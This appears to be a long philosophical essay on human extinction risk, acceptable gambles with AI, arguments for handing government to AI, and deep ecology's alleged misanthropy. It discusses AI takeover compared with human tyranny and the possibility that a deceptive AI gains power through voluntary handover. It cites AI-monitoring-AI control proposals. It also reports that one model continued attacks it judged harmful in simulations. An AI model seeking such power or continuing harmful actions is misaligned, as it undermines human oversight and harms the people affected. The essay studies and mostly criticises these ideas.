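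Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) followed up on the earlier work in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, using samples from the United States and China. They did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent, so the study is only partly a replication. Between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

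The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Someone can put healthcare first and still refuse a 1 per cent gamble with everyone's lives, so these thresholds are not acceptable risks in the formula's sense. The median American threshold also fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent when the researchers first asked about a threat to a city of a million people. Yet this hardly changed how Americans ranked extinction against other problems, so survey answers are a poor guide to what people would accept.

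### Who may take the gamble?

A gamble can be good for people on average and still be wrong to impose on them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his family as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and they can because the driver asks first instead of imposing the risk on them.

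AI companies have not asked people how much risk of extinction they would accept. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent. Under Bostrom's simplest model, longer lives would easily justify that risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from other dangers, so Amodei's range is too high for him. Aaronson calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter".

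Häggström declines to give his own figure, but says that it is far below the present risk. He also warns against applying a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Even a risk of one in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

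In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker answers the moral objection by pointing out that we risk other people's lives all the time, such as when we drive to work or pass on the flu. He is right that a ban on all such risks would be absurd, and Häggström accepts that some are too small to matter. But we tolerate driving because the danger on each journey is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A driver who took a one-in-five chance of killing a pedestrian would go to prison, even if he was rushing medicine to a hospital.

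Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A surgeon who knew that an operation would help the average patient on a ward would still need each patient's consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence.

A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it isn't informed consent in the medical sense, because the minority can't opt out. Häggström acknowledges, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. He settles for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

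People who want to stop AI face a version of the same problem. A dying woman might gladly take the gamble, and if AI could have cured her, a ban would shorten her life without her agreement. Her claim is serious, and it is a good reason not to delay longer than safety requires. But it is weaker than other people's claim not to be killed. A patient who will die without a new kidney still may not take one from a stranger.

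## Handing decisions to AI because humans govern badly

To support handing decisions to AI, a person need only believe that humans judge and govern too poorly to keep control (the competence verdict) or, more mildly, that AI will govern better. Supporters don't have to think that human lives go badly or that machines matter more than people. Nobody would have to die in a handover, and people might live very comfortably under AI rule.

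### The argument from lives saved

Madison Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for Axios, attributes the following reasoning to Anthropic's Dario Amodei "and others":

1. AI will one day cure diseases and prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person can.
2. From then on, keeping humans in control will cost lives.
3. Paying that price is irrational, and perhaps unethical.
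4. People should therefore hand over control.

Proponents compare handing decisions to AI with switching to self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 40,000 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 10,000. Each further year of human driving would then cause 30,000 avoidable deaths, and the pleasure of driving seems a poor reason to accept them.

The example is persuasive partly because everyone agrees on what a good journey is. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car gets her there safely. Governments also have to choose their goals, as when they decide whether to spend the next billion on schools or on care for the old. An AI might predict the effects of each choice far better than any minister, but its predictions wouldn't settle how much each effect matters.

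Cars are also much easier to test. After 3,000 journeys without a serious crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious crashes is below about one in 1,000 journeys, and the manufacturer can recall a faulty model. A permanent handover would happen only once, and nobody could recall the AI afterwards.

*Handing over humanity* (2026), by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander describes several kinds of handover to AI. Teslo thinks he favours the one called "God", which would let an AI choose the goals too. Once people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

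Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Her question is especially awkward for someone who believes humans govern badly, because fallible humans would have to make this judgment, their last and most important decision. Alexander could reply that it is easier to choose a good judge than to be one. Patients choose good surgeons without being able to operate, but they rely on track records and on other surgeons who can spot a bad one.

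### A human tyrant or an AI one

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether we should prefer a person with absolute power to an AI with absolute power. He is comparing AI rule with human dictatorship, which is much worse than ordinary democracy.

Davidson gives two main reasons to prefer the AI. The first is that most people fall far short of human moral standards, whereas current models are generally patient, honest and unselfish. The second is that evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers can choose what to reward in an AI and monitor its behaviour.

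He also gives reasons to prefer the human. Future AIs may receive much more training in economically useful work, and proportionally less in being good. An AI takeover would also suggest that the developers had failed to align that AI, even if most AIs are aligned. The same caution applies to people, since anyone who seizes absolute power is unlikely to be typical of humankind.

An AI given power voluntarily would not have seized it, so this evidence against the AI would be missing. That helps the case for handover, although a deceptive AI might try to gain power in exactly this way. The comparison with a human tyrant also matters only if tyranny is a likely alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary government is worth 80, AI rule 40 and a human tyrant 20. Handover is then better only if the chance of tyranny is above two-thirds. If AI rule were worth 70, a chance above one in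 six would be enough.

Davidson's low opinion of the average person is plausible, but it doesn't favour AI rule over democracy. Courts, elections and term limits exist because their designers expected officials to be selfish sometimes. Someone who distrusts individuals has at least as much reason to divide power among many of them as to give it all to an AI.

### The dispute of November 2026

In an essay published on 11 November 2026, Teslo uses the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that this was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

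Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had described a similar mood in a Harvard lecture in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people in the industry share this "silent consensus" because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball later published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a statement of his own views. If he is right, many people who expect a handover don't have a low opinion of humanity.

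Mills's report followed on 25 November. Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills wrote that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The phrase leaves the number of employees unclear. Mills also cited a company slide from several years ago, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

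Executives at rival companies had already publicly opposed the idea without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for people losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

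Amodei replied to Axios within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that people should not give up governing themselves, even if a central authority could decide more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

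According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used for a gradual handover. But he said his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else.

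In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) replied on 5 December that support for handover was a "reasonable inference" from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks do suggest such support. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in humans. *The Straits Times* notes that his November post did not address his previous remarks.

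But Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which humans would decide less well than AI. Amodei thus rejects the inference that humans should not decide where they decide worse, and the argument for handover depends on that inference. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also doubts whether our political systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI will bring, yet he says he believes deeply in "humanity's spirit and its nobility". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the November denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

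Amodei's public record therefore shows that he wants AI to take over many important tasks, but not that he wants people to give up self-government. It can't establish what he privately believes. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one newcomer's impression rather than a survey result.

Mowshowitz makes a more troubling point, which applies even if every denial is sincere. He says company leaders know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only real alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that people can stay in charge, but he expects this to fail on the present path. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do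 that.

### When tasks add up to government

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks resembles one that democracies already use. Many of them let a central bank set interest rates because its economists do this better than politicians would. The public still governs, because its representatives decide what the bank is for and can change its leaders or its powers. On this model, an AI could make many decisions without ruling anybody if people could take the decisions back.

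Some tasks are hard to classify because they are also powers of government. In February, Amodei told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Such weapons would choose their own targets, which is a task but also one of the gravest powers a state has. Distributing an economy's resources is likewise both a task and much of what governments do.

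People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If an official had to approve 960 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, she would have 30 seconds for each. She could refuse any of them but would rarely know which to refuse, so she would approve nearly all of them, and the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

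AI companies may reach this point before governments do. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but he doesn't say where the limit should be. A company could avoid full autonomy by keeping one person in the process and still hand many decisions to AI.

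### Expertise and authority

The idea that the most capable people should rule is much older than AI. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. He is right that they should listen to a navigator, but knowing how to reach a port doesn't entitle the navigator to choose which port the passengers are going to. The philosopher David Estlund calls the move from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the expert/boss fallacy.

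Defenders of handover can reasonably reply that a patient who refuses her doctor's advice mainly harms herself, while bad government harms many people, including those who voted for something better. Parents whose child dies because of a foolish health policy will find little comfort in its legitimacy. So people have a claim to competent government as well as to a say in it. Amodei's "never" may be too strong, since most democracies accept some loss of self-government in an emergency.

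People usually limit the power they delegate. The Roman Republic traditionally appointed dictators for no more than six months, and it did not survive Caesar's appointment for life. A majority could vote for a permanent handover to AI, which would be far more legitimate than a decision by a company. But it would deny the vote to everyone born later, who might have good reasons to want it.

Garrison Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei praises democratic control of AI while building machines to replace human workers, a project no one has voted for. Lovely adds that people would not vote for it given the chance, and there is now some evidence for this.

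*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
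| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, but the wording probably matters more. An AI-run future and a world run by superintelligent AI sound similar, yet the shares of people who reject them differ by eight points. "All major decisions" is also a demanding phrase, and someone could agree with it and still be willing to let an AI fly her plane.

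The figures also show that many people distinguish between having powerful AI and being ruled by it. While 68 per cent want humans to make the major decisions, only 45 per cent want no superintelligent agents at all, so at least 23 per cent want humans to make those decisions without wanting to rule out superintelligent agents. They might accept a superintelligent adviser.

Public dislike of AI rule is evidence about consent and affects how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that AI would govern badly, because a majority can be wrong about that. Teslo points out that the public is being asked to accept perhaps a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a future that most people find unappealing. In the earlier example, a benefit of 10 against a loss of 100 justified a risk of up to 9 per cent. If people value the promised future at only 1, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The true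 benefit is presumably higher than 1, since people who dislike the idea of AI rule may still want the cures.

### Whether AI has earned the trust

Mills writes that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. These breakthroughs are good evidence of ability, but they come from a field where others can check the work. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but the effects of a pension reform may take 30 years to appear, and people will still disagree about whether they were good.

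Ability is also different from good character. An official who behaved like Claude Mythos 5 would not get more power. The model was capable enough to attack a real software project, and in simulations it often continued attacks that it separately judged harmful.

Anthropic's instructions to its models reflect this worry. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reasoning extends the doubt about human competence to AI. It doesn't depend on a high opinion of human judgement, only on people being able to notice and correct some of the errors that a model can't detect in itself.

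That reason would grow weaker if researchers learned to verify a model's values, whereas Amodei's appeal to self-determination would apply even to a perfectly trustworthy AI. Legislators could then give such an AI more and more work while keeping the power to dismiss it, as they do with a central banker, but they might find that power hard to use. If the AI ran the hospitals so well that replacing it would cause thousands of deaths a year, each new parliament would have a strong reason to leave it in place, and after a few decades perhaps nobody would know how to run a hospital without it.

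## Deep ecology and a world without humans

Environmental philosophers compared people with the rest of nature long before anyone seriously compared people with AI, and critics have accused these philosophers of misanthropy for decades. The dispute also bears on arguments for artificial successors, since Dietrich's first complaint against humanity is that it is destroying other species. Deep ecology is the movement most often accused of misanthropy.

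### The platform

The Norwegian philosopher and mountaineer Arne Naess introduced the name in 1973. As Drengson (1995), in *The Deep Ecology Movement*, explains, "deep" refers partly to how far people question their own purposes. A "shallow" environmentalist might ask how to make a factory cleaner, while a deep one would also ask whether anyone needs what it makes. Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions later wrote a platform of eight principles, which say roughly this:

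1. The flourishing of human and nonhuman life has value in itself, whether or not nonhuman life is useful to people.
2. The richness and diversity of life also have value in themselves.
3. Humans have no right to reduce this richness except to satisfy vital needs.
4. Human life and cultures could flourish with a much smaller population, and nonhuman life needs such a decrease.
5. Humans now interfere too much with the nonhuman world, and the situation is getting worse.
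6. Economic, technological and ideological policies must therefore change.
7. People should care more about the quality of life and less about an ever higher standard of living.
8. Anyone who accepts these points has an obligation to help bring about the changes.

Critics object most to the first and fourth principles, but neither is a claim that humans are bad. The first is that human and nonhuman life both have value in themselves. The fourth is about population size. A lake that can feed 50 families will soon be empty if 500 families fish it, however considerate they are.

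A smaller population also does not require anyone to die early, since numbers would fall over a few generations if couples had fewer children. The fourth principle could still be mistaken, for instance if a shrinking society could not support its old people, but that would be a mistake about economics.

The fifth principle criticises what humans do, and someone could use it to condemn humanity morally. But they would have to add that the damage comes from bad character rather than ignorance or sheer numbers, and the platform doesn't claim that.

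The third principle makes an exception for people, letting them reduce the richness of life to meet vital needs. It doesn't define which needs are vital, so a farmer clearing a forest to feed his children and a developer clearing it for a golf course could both try to use the exception. Drengson adds that someone who is moved more by human suffering than by other suffering can still support the movement, but a supporter can't accept the destruction of other life purely for convenience and profit.

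### Counting people like deer

*Animal Liberation* (1980), a paper by the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, takes a much harsher view. It shares its main title with Peter Singer's book but argues against Singer's approach, which starts from the suffering of individual animals. Callicott starts instead from the *land ethic* of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, which holds that actions are right when they tend to "preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". This community includes plants, soils and waters as well as animals.

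On this view, an individual's value depends on its relation to the whole. A honey bee may deserve more consideration than a rabbit, although rabbits are more sensitive, because bees do more for the community and rabbits are plentiful. Callicott says that the preciousness of an individual deer is inversely proportional to the number of deer, and that environmentalists apply the same logic to people. He suggests there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. There are probably between one and two million bears, so the human population would be about two to four million, roughly that of one large city.

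He then remarks that the extent of misanthropy in modern environmentalism can be taken as "a measure of the degree to which it is biocentric". An environmentalism that managed nature only for people's benefit would give humans a special kind of value, so he treats harsh words about humans as a sign that a writer values nature for itself. His examples include the novelist Edward Abbey, who said he would sooner kill a man than a snake, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wanted no rescue vehicles in wilderness areas, even for badly injured hikers.

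Callicott's rule ranks a member of a rare species above a member of a common one. By that rule, each of eight billion people would be worth equally little, whether they were good or bad. So although Callicott uses the word "misanthropy", his reasoning contains no moral verdict and is closer to the comparative one.

Taken literally, the rule also has the strange consequence that a species' total value doesn't depend on its population, as long as some members survive. If each of a species' N members has a value of k/N, where k is a constant, then together they have a value of N × k/N = k, whether there are eight billion humans or eight thousand. The deaths of nearly everyone would therefore destroy no value, but the deaths of the last few people would destroy all of it. So the rule doesn't support human extinction, but it is a terrible guide to how to treat people, because it leaves out what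 each person loses by dying.

### "Environmental fascism"

Critics soon objected that this might permit culling humans. Conservationists shoot deer when there are too many for a forest to support, and Leopold called humans "plain" members of the same community. As *Inherit the Wasteland* states the objection, anyone who would cull a species for the good of the whole must also accept culling people or be glaringly inconsistent. William Aiken argued that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90 per cent of humans. Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, called such views "environmental fascism" in 1983. According to Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment*, many critics thought the misanthropic implication reduced the theory to absurdity.

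Regan objects that the land ethic sacrifices individuals to a collective. People can do that without thinking badly of the individuals. A general who throws away his soldiers' lives may think very highly of them. Regan's objection can therefore be right even if the charge of misanthropy is wrong, and it is the more serious of the two.

The word "fascism" is harder to justify. NYU Press' *Ecofascism* defines an ecofascist regime as one that uses authoritarian measures to achieve its major goal of protecting nature, and says that no such regime has existed. Nazi Germany did combine an authoritarianism that overrode all individual liberties with a racism that claimed to protect German blood and land. Leopold's principle shares the authoritarianism if it replaces individual rights, but it has nothing to do with race.

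Callicott, in *The land ethic*, agrees that the land ethic would be "monstrous" if it required mass killing. He replies that it adds to our older duties rather than replacing them, just as becoming a citizen doesn't cancel anyone's duties to their family. He proposes two rules for when duties conflict. Duties to older and closer communities come first, except that duties based on stronger interests override duties based on weaker ones.

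He applies the rules to the dispute over logging in the American Northwest, where cutting old forests threatened the spotted owl. The first rule puts the loggers' claims before the owl's. The second reverses that order, because the loggers stand to lose jobs, which they can be compensated for, while the owl faces extinction. If saving the trees meant killing the loggers, he says, the duty to the loggers would come first.

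Callicott's two rules do answer Regan, since they rule out culling people as though they were deer. The second rule is the weak point because Callicott doesn't explain how to compare the strength of a person's interests with the strength of a forest's. He admits that he uses the word "interests" for lack of a better one. A critic could accept both rules and still worry that someone might judge an ecosystem's survival to be a stronger interest than a few human lives.

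In *‘Back Together Again’ Again*, Callicott (1998) nonetheless retreats from the 1980 paper. He calls it "infamous", repudiates many of its conclusions and says he wrote a 1988 paper to correct its "excesses". He still thinks concern for individual animals differs from concern for species and ecosystems, but says he exaggerated the contrast to make it clear. He also discusses an overcrowded lifeboat from which either a dog or a child must go, and finds it morally repugnant even to consider the question seriously. Under the 1980 paper's rule, a wolf in that boat would have had a stronger claim to stay than the child, because wolves are rarer.

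### Famine, and who "humanity" is

Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical environmental group Earth First!, applied similar thinking to real people. In a magazine interview, he said that giving aid to Ethiopia during its famine was the worst thing to do, and that "the best thing would be to just let nature seek its own balance" while people starved. He also opposed letting the United States serve as an "overflow valve" for Latin America, arguing that immigration put more pressure on "the resources we have in the USA".

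In *Social Ecology versus Deep Ecology*, Murray Bookchin (1987) quotes these remarks angrily. Bookchin was an anarchist who held that people's domination of nature grows out of their domination of each other. He asks what it could mean for nature to seek its balance in a region that colonialism and agribusiness had already ravaged, and who counts as the "we" who own America's resources.

Foreman's remarks are callous, but they depend on a factual claim, that saving people now leads to more people and more damage later, and a bridge premise, that one may let people starve to prevent this. They don't require the idea that Ethiopians, or humans in general, are wicked. The factual claim is doubtful. Birth rates usually fall once parents can expect their children to survive, and in Ethiopia they have fallen from about seven children per woman in the 1980s to about four. The famine was also hardly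 natural, since civil war helped to cause it. Even if the factual claim were true, the bridge premise would be indefensible, because a starving child has done nothing to forfeit help. As for immigration, it doesn't increase the number of human beings.

Bookchin objects more broadly that deep ecologists blame "a vague species called humanity", as though the poor and the exploited were as responsible as the rich and the exploiters. This challenges the assumption that humankind as a whole is responsible for the terrible things people do. It also weakens the case for focusing on population. Suppose the richest tenth of people cause half of all environmental damage and the poorest half cause a tenth. If the poorest half had never been born, 90 per cent of the damage would remain.

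He also argues that human societies, unlike beehives, can change radically because their members can decide to change them. But he doesn't think a change of attitude towards nature would be enough. Ancient Egyptians worshipped animal-headed gods and used the Nile with ecological care, yet their rulers oppressed millions of serfs.

His point about blame has limits. Poorer societies often adopt the habits of rich ones as soon as they can afford them. If nearly everyone would do the same damage given the money, the rich differ from the poor mainly in opportunity. That would again support a judgment against humankind as a whole, but it would be for what people are disposed to do rather than what they have done, and nobody deserves punishment for damage they would have caused if they had been richer.

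Bookchin also goes too far when he compares this "eco-brutalism" to the thinking that led to Auschwitz. *Ecofascism*, an essay by a supporter of deep ecology, accuses some social ecologists of slandering the movement by making such links to the Nazis. Drengson answers the charge of misanthropy by saying that no supporters of deep ecology are anti-human, because its first principle recognises the inherent worth of humans. He adds that people who make misanthropic statements have not explained how these fit with that principle.

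Drengson is right about the platform, which is plainly inconsistent with leaving people to starve. But if a supporter is anyone who endorses the platform, and misanthropic remarks show that a person doesn't really endorse it, then almost by definition no supporter is a misanthrope, and the claim tells us little about the people in the movement. Foreman made his remarks about Ethiopia in an interview with Bill Devall, who wrote the book *Deep Ecology* with Sessions, and Bookchin complains that Devall didn't react to them at all. Charles Rubin is kinder in a review in The New Atlantis, where he observes that the deep ecologists of the 1980s seldom stressed antihumanism as openly as the later writers Kirsch describes.

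Foreman and Bookchin met for a public discussion in New York in November 1989. The audience expected a fight, but *Defending the Earth* (Bookchin and Foreman, 1991) records that Bookchin said he stood "shoulder to shoulder" with everyone in Earth First! who was trying to save the wilderness. Foreman acknowledged that corporate greed and the power of competing states threatened human dignity as well as nature, which is much closer to Bookchin's diagnosis than to blaming humans as a species.

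### Force and consent

The Finnish fisherman and writer Pentti Linkola (1932–2020) wanted far fewer people, living simply under an authoritarian state, and he endorsed mass violence as a way to reduce the population. He thought that people in a democracy would never restrain their own consumption, which is a judgment about their competence as much as their morals.

The premise that humans are greedy gives poor support to Linkola's politics, because a dictator and his officials would belong to the same species as everyone else, with fewer people able to stop them. It gives no support to violence, just as a landlord whose house is overcrowded can stop taking new tenants but may not harm the ones he has. Even Linkola didn't want a world without humans. He started a foundation that buys old forests to protect them.

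The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight founded in 1991, does want a world without humans, but it is far gentler. It asks people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover, and it rejects force. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and someone who hated mankind would not say the first half. The movement judges humanity by its effect on nature, which brings it close to the moral verdict, but its bridge premise is only that people should choose not to create more humans.

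Like Shiller, the movement still needs to explain why the population should fall to zero rather than to a much lower level. One answer is that a smaller population might grow again and restart the damage. But anyone who could persuade every couple on Earth to have no children could surely persuade most of them to stop at one or two.

### Todd May's question

The American philosopher Todd May asked in a 2018 *New York Times* essay whether human extinction would be a tragedy. He suggested that it might be a tragedy and still make the world better. He developed the question in a book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), which Ian James Kidd reviews in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*.

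May begins with what humans add to the world. David Benatar, a philosopher who opposes having children, holds that human life is so miserable that it is better never to have been born. May replies that life is usually better than that, although many people's lives are awful. People also create and appreciate beauty, discover truths and reflect on how to live. He thinks the world would be "a bit hollowed out" without anyone to do these things.

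From this he subtracts the suffering that humans inflict on animals, above all in factory farms. The result depends heavily on how much weight the animals get. People slaughter over 80 billion land animals a year, or about ten for each person alive. Suppose a year of one person's life adds 10 units of value. The net value per person is 5 units if each of those ten animals' lives contains a net 0.5 units of suffering, but −10 if each contains 2 units. Nobody knows how to measure the value of a person's life or the suffering in an animal's well enough to choose between these figures.

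Even the second result would not favour extinction if people could close the farms, because that would stop most of the suffering and keep the human goods. Extinction also would not end animal suffering. Shiller thinks wild animals lead such bad lives that he would replace them as well, and if he is right, a planet without people might still be a dreadful place.

May concludes that the world might be better off without humans if they can't find a more morally sensitive way to live. He proposes ending factory farming and greatly reducing the human population. But he isn't optimistic, because the suffering people cause to animals has increased over time despite moral progress elsewhere.

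Kidd is sympathetic but thinks May doesn't need to weigh human goods against human harms. We can condemn a farmer's cruelty to a pig without comparing the pig's pain with the farmer's happiness. Following David Cooper, Kidd would describe failings such as greed and mindlessness and show how pervasive they are in human practices. This is a better way to reach a moral verdict, since a cruel man doesn't become less cruel by enjoying music. But it doesn't settle whether the world would be better without humans. That question requires some weighing, because extinction would end people's enjoyment of music as well as their cruelty.

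Kidd also argues that the abilities May defends, which make human life rich, are what make its failings moral ones. May imagines a congress of animals that might condemn humanity to extinction. A congress of gazelles might do the same to lions, but lions can't understand what they do to gazelles. People can understand what they do to animals, and they use reason and cooperation to run the farms. Kidd's argument seems right, though the same abilities would also allow people to stop.

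May suggests that extinction might be "a proper retribution" for what humans have done. Kidd asks whether people should instead stay to repair some of the damage. Extinction would be a seriously flawed punishment, because the offenders would mostly be dead by the time humanity died out. The last generation would be punished instead, including people who had never harmed an animal, and nobody would be left to restore a river or care for the billions of farm animals that humans have bred to depend on them.

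### Lovelock's heirs

The British scientist James Lovelock imagined a world in which humans are no longer in charge but the Earth is still alive. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on the planet. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that artificial beings would emerge from today's AI, improve themselves and think roughly 10,000 times faster than people, so that one of our minutes would seem to them about as long as a week.

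Lovelock expected these electronic beings to protect the living world for their own sake. The Sun is slowly growing hotter, and plants and algae help keep the Earth cool. An overheated planet would endanger the electronic beings too, so they would have a reason to keep those organisms alive.

This argument depends on what machines can withstand and how the planet stays cool, so it needs no low estimate of humans. Lovelock said in a 2010 *Guardian* interview that people were too stupid to prevent climate change, but he doesn't use that claim as a premise here. In *Novacene* he is proud of humans as the first beings to understand the cosmos. He also values them partly for starting something greater, which is the stepping-stone view, but he uses it to reconcile readers to the change, not to show that the machines will keep the Earth cool.

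The argument gives the machines less reason to protect people than to protect forests and algae, which would go on cooling the planet if humans disappeared. Humans warm it by burning fuel. The machines might also find another way to cool the Earth, or move somewhere colder. If they stayed and relied on living things, they might well agree with Naess and Sessions that there should be far fewer people.

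## Is humanity morally bad, and what would follow?

Dietrich supports the moral verdict with a theory about evolution, so his case for it is weaker if the theory is wrong. Svoboda reaches the same verdict without explaining why people behave badly, because he only wants to describe them accurately.

Svoboda begins with an invented case in which a probe finds a distant planet where one intelligent species is driving many others to extinction. Its members know what they are doing and how to stop. They could bear the sacrifice of stopping, but most of them would rather not. He thinks we would condemn them, though not rodents that did the same damage. To be consistent, we would then have to condemn ourselves.

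His full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have committed many atrocities and still do.
2. Very many people carried them out or made them possible.
3. Many people don't take morality seriously.
4. People's bad features matter more, morally, than their good ones.
5. So humans in general are morally bad.

He thinks the four premises make the conclusion the most plausible description of humankind, but he doesn't present this as a proof, since someone could accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. He also doesn't rely on any particular moral theory, only on beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that murder is wrong and that it is bad to make animals suffer needlessly.

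The evidence of atrocities is overwhelming, even for a reader who disagrees with Svoboda about some cases. He points out that people who disagree about who was right in a particular war can still agree that in nearly every war at least one side is in the wrong.

Svoboda's evidence that people don't take morality seriously is more mixed. Each year he asks his students what they would do with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story. Many say anonymously that they would steal or spy on their friends. None has admitted to planning a murder, but none has refused the ring on principle either. He concedes that this is weak evidence, and students may just enjoy answering a question about a magic ring. Better evidence is that almost all of them keep buying factory-farmed products after learning how the animals are treated, even though some are disgusted.

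### How much more a bad deed weighs

People also do a great deal of good, so Svoboda has to explain why it doesn't cancel the harm. His *Asymmetry Thesis* holds that a morally bad feature counts for significantly more than an otherwise equal good one. If a woman has saved five lives and committed one murder, we judge her mainly as a murderer, even if each life she saved was worth as much as the one she took. Svoboda compares this to a slash in a painting, which can ruin the whole work even if 95 per cent of the canvas is untouched.

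"Significantly more" could mean many weights, and the verdict depends on which one we choose. Suppose a town's people do 1,000 units of good and 200 units of harm in a year. If each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of good, the town's score is 1,000 − 200w.

| Weight on harm (w) | The town's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +800 |
| 3 | +400 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | −1,000 |

The same people with the same deeds are good on balance if wrongdoing gets a weight of 3, and bad if it gets a weight of 10. Svoboda would reject the arithmetic, since he thinks attempts to measure moral value leave out a lot and distort even more. But even without numbers, two people could know the same history and accept the Asymmetry Thesis, yet disagree about humanity because one gives wrongdoing much more weight. Svoboda doesn't say how they could settle the disagreement.

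Common sense doesn't weigh all wrongs equally against good deeds. A nurse who has saved five patients and told one lie is not a bad person. The asymmetry between wrongs and good deeds is strong for grave wrongs but weak for small ones, and most people's wrongs are small, as Dietrich's list of ordinary vices showed.

The painting comparison has another problem, because a painting is a single work, as a person's life is in a way, while humankind is more like a gallery. One slashed canvas doesn't ruin a gallery, so a critic would have to find damage in most of the pictures to condemn it all.

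### Vices in ordinary life

David Cooper looks for that kind of widespread damage. *Virtuous Misanthropes* (Halwani, 2024) lists the six main clusters of failings that Cooper describes: hatred, loutishness, mindlessness, bad faith, vanity and greed. Mindlessness includes carelessness and prejudice, and bad faith includes lying to oneself. Someone who buys a cheap chicken probably doesn't hate it, but she may not have thought about how it lived, and may prefer not to find out.

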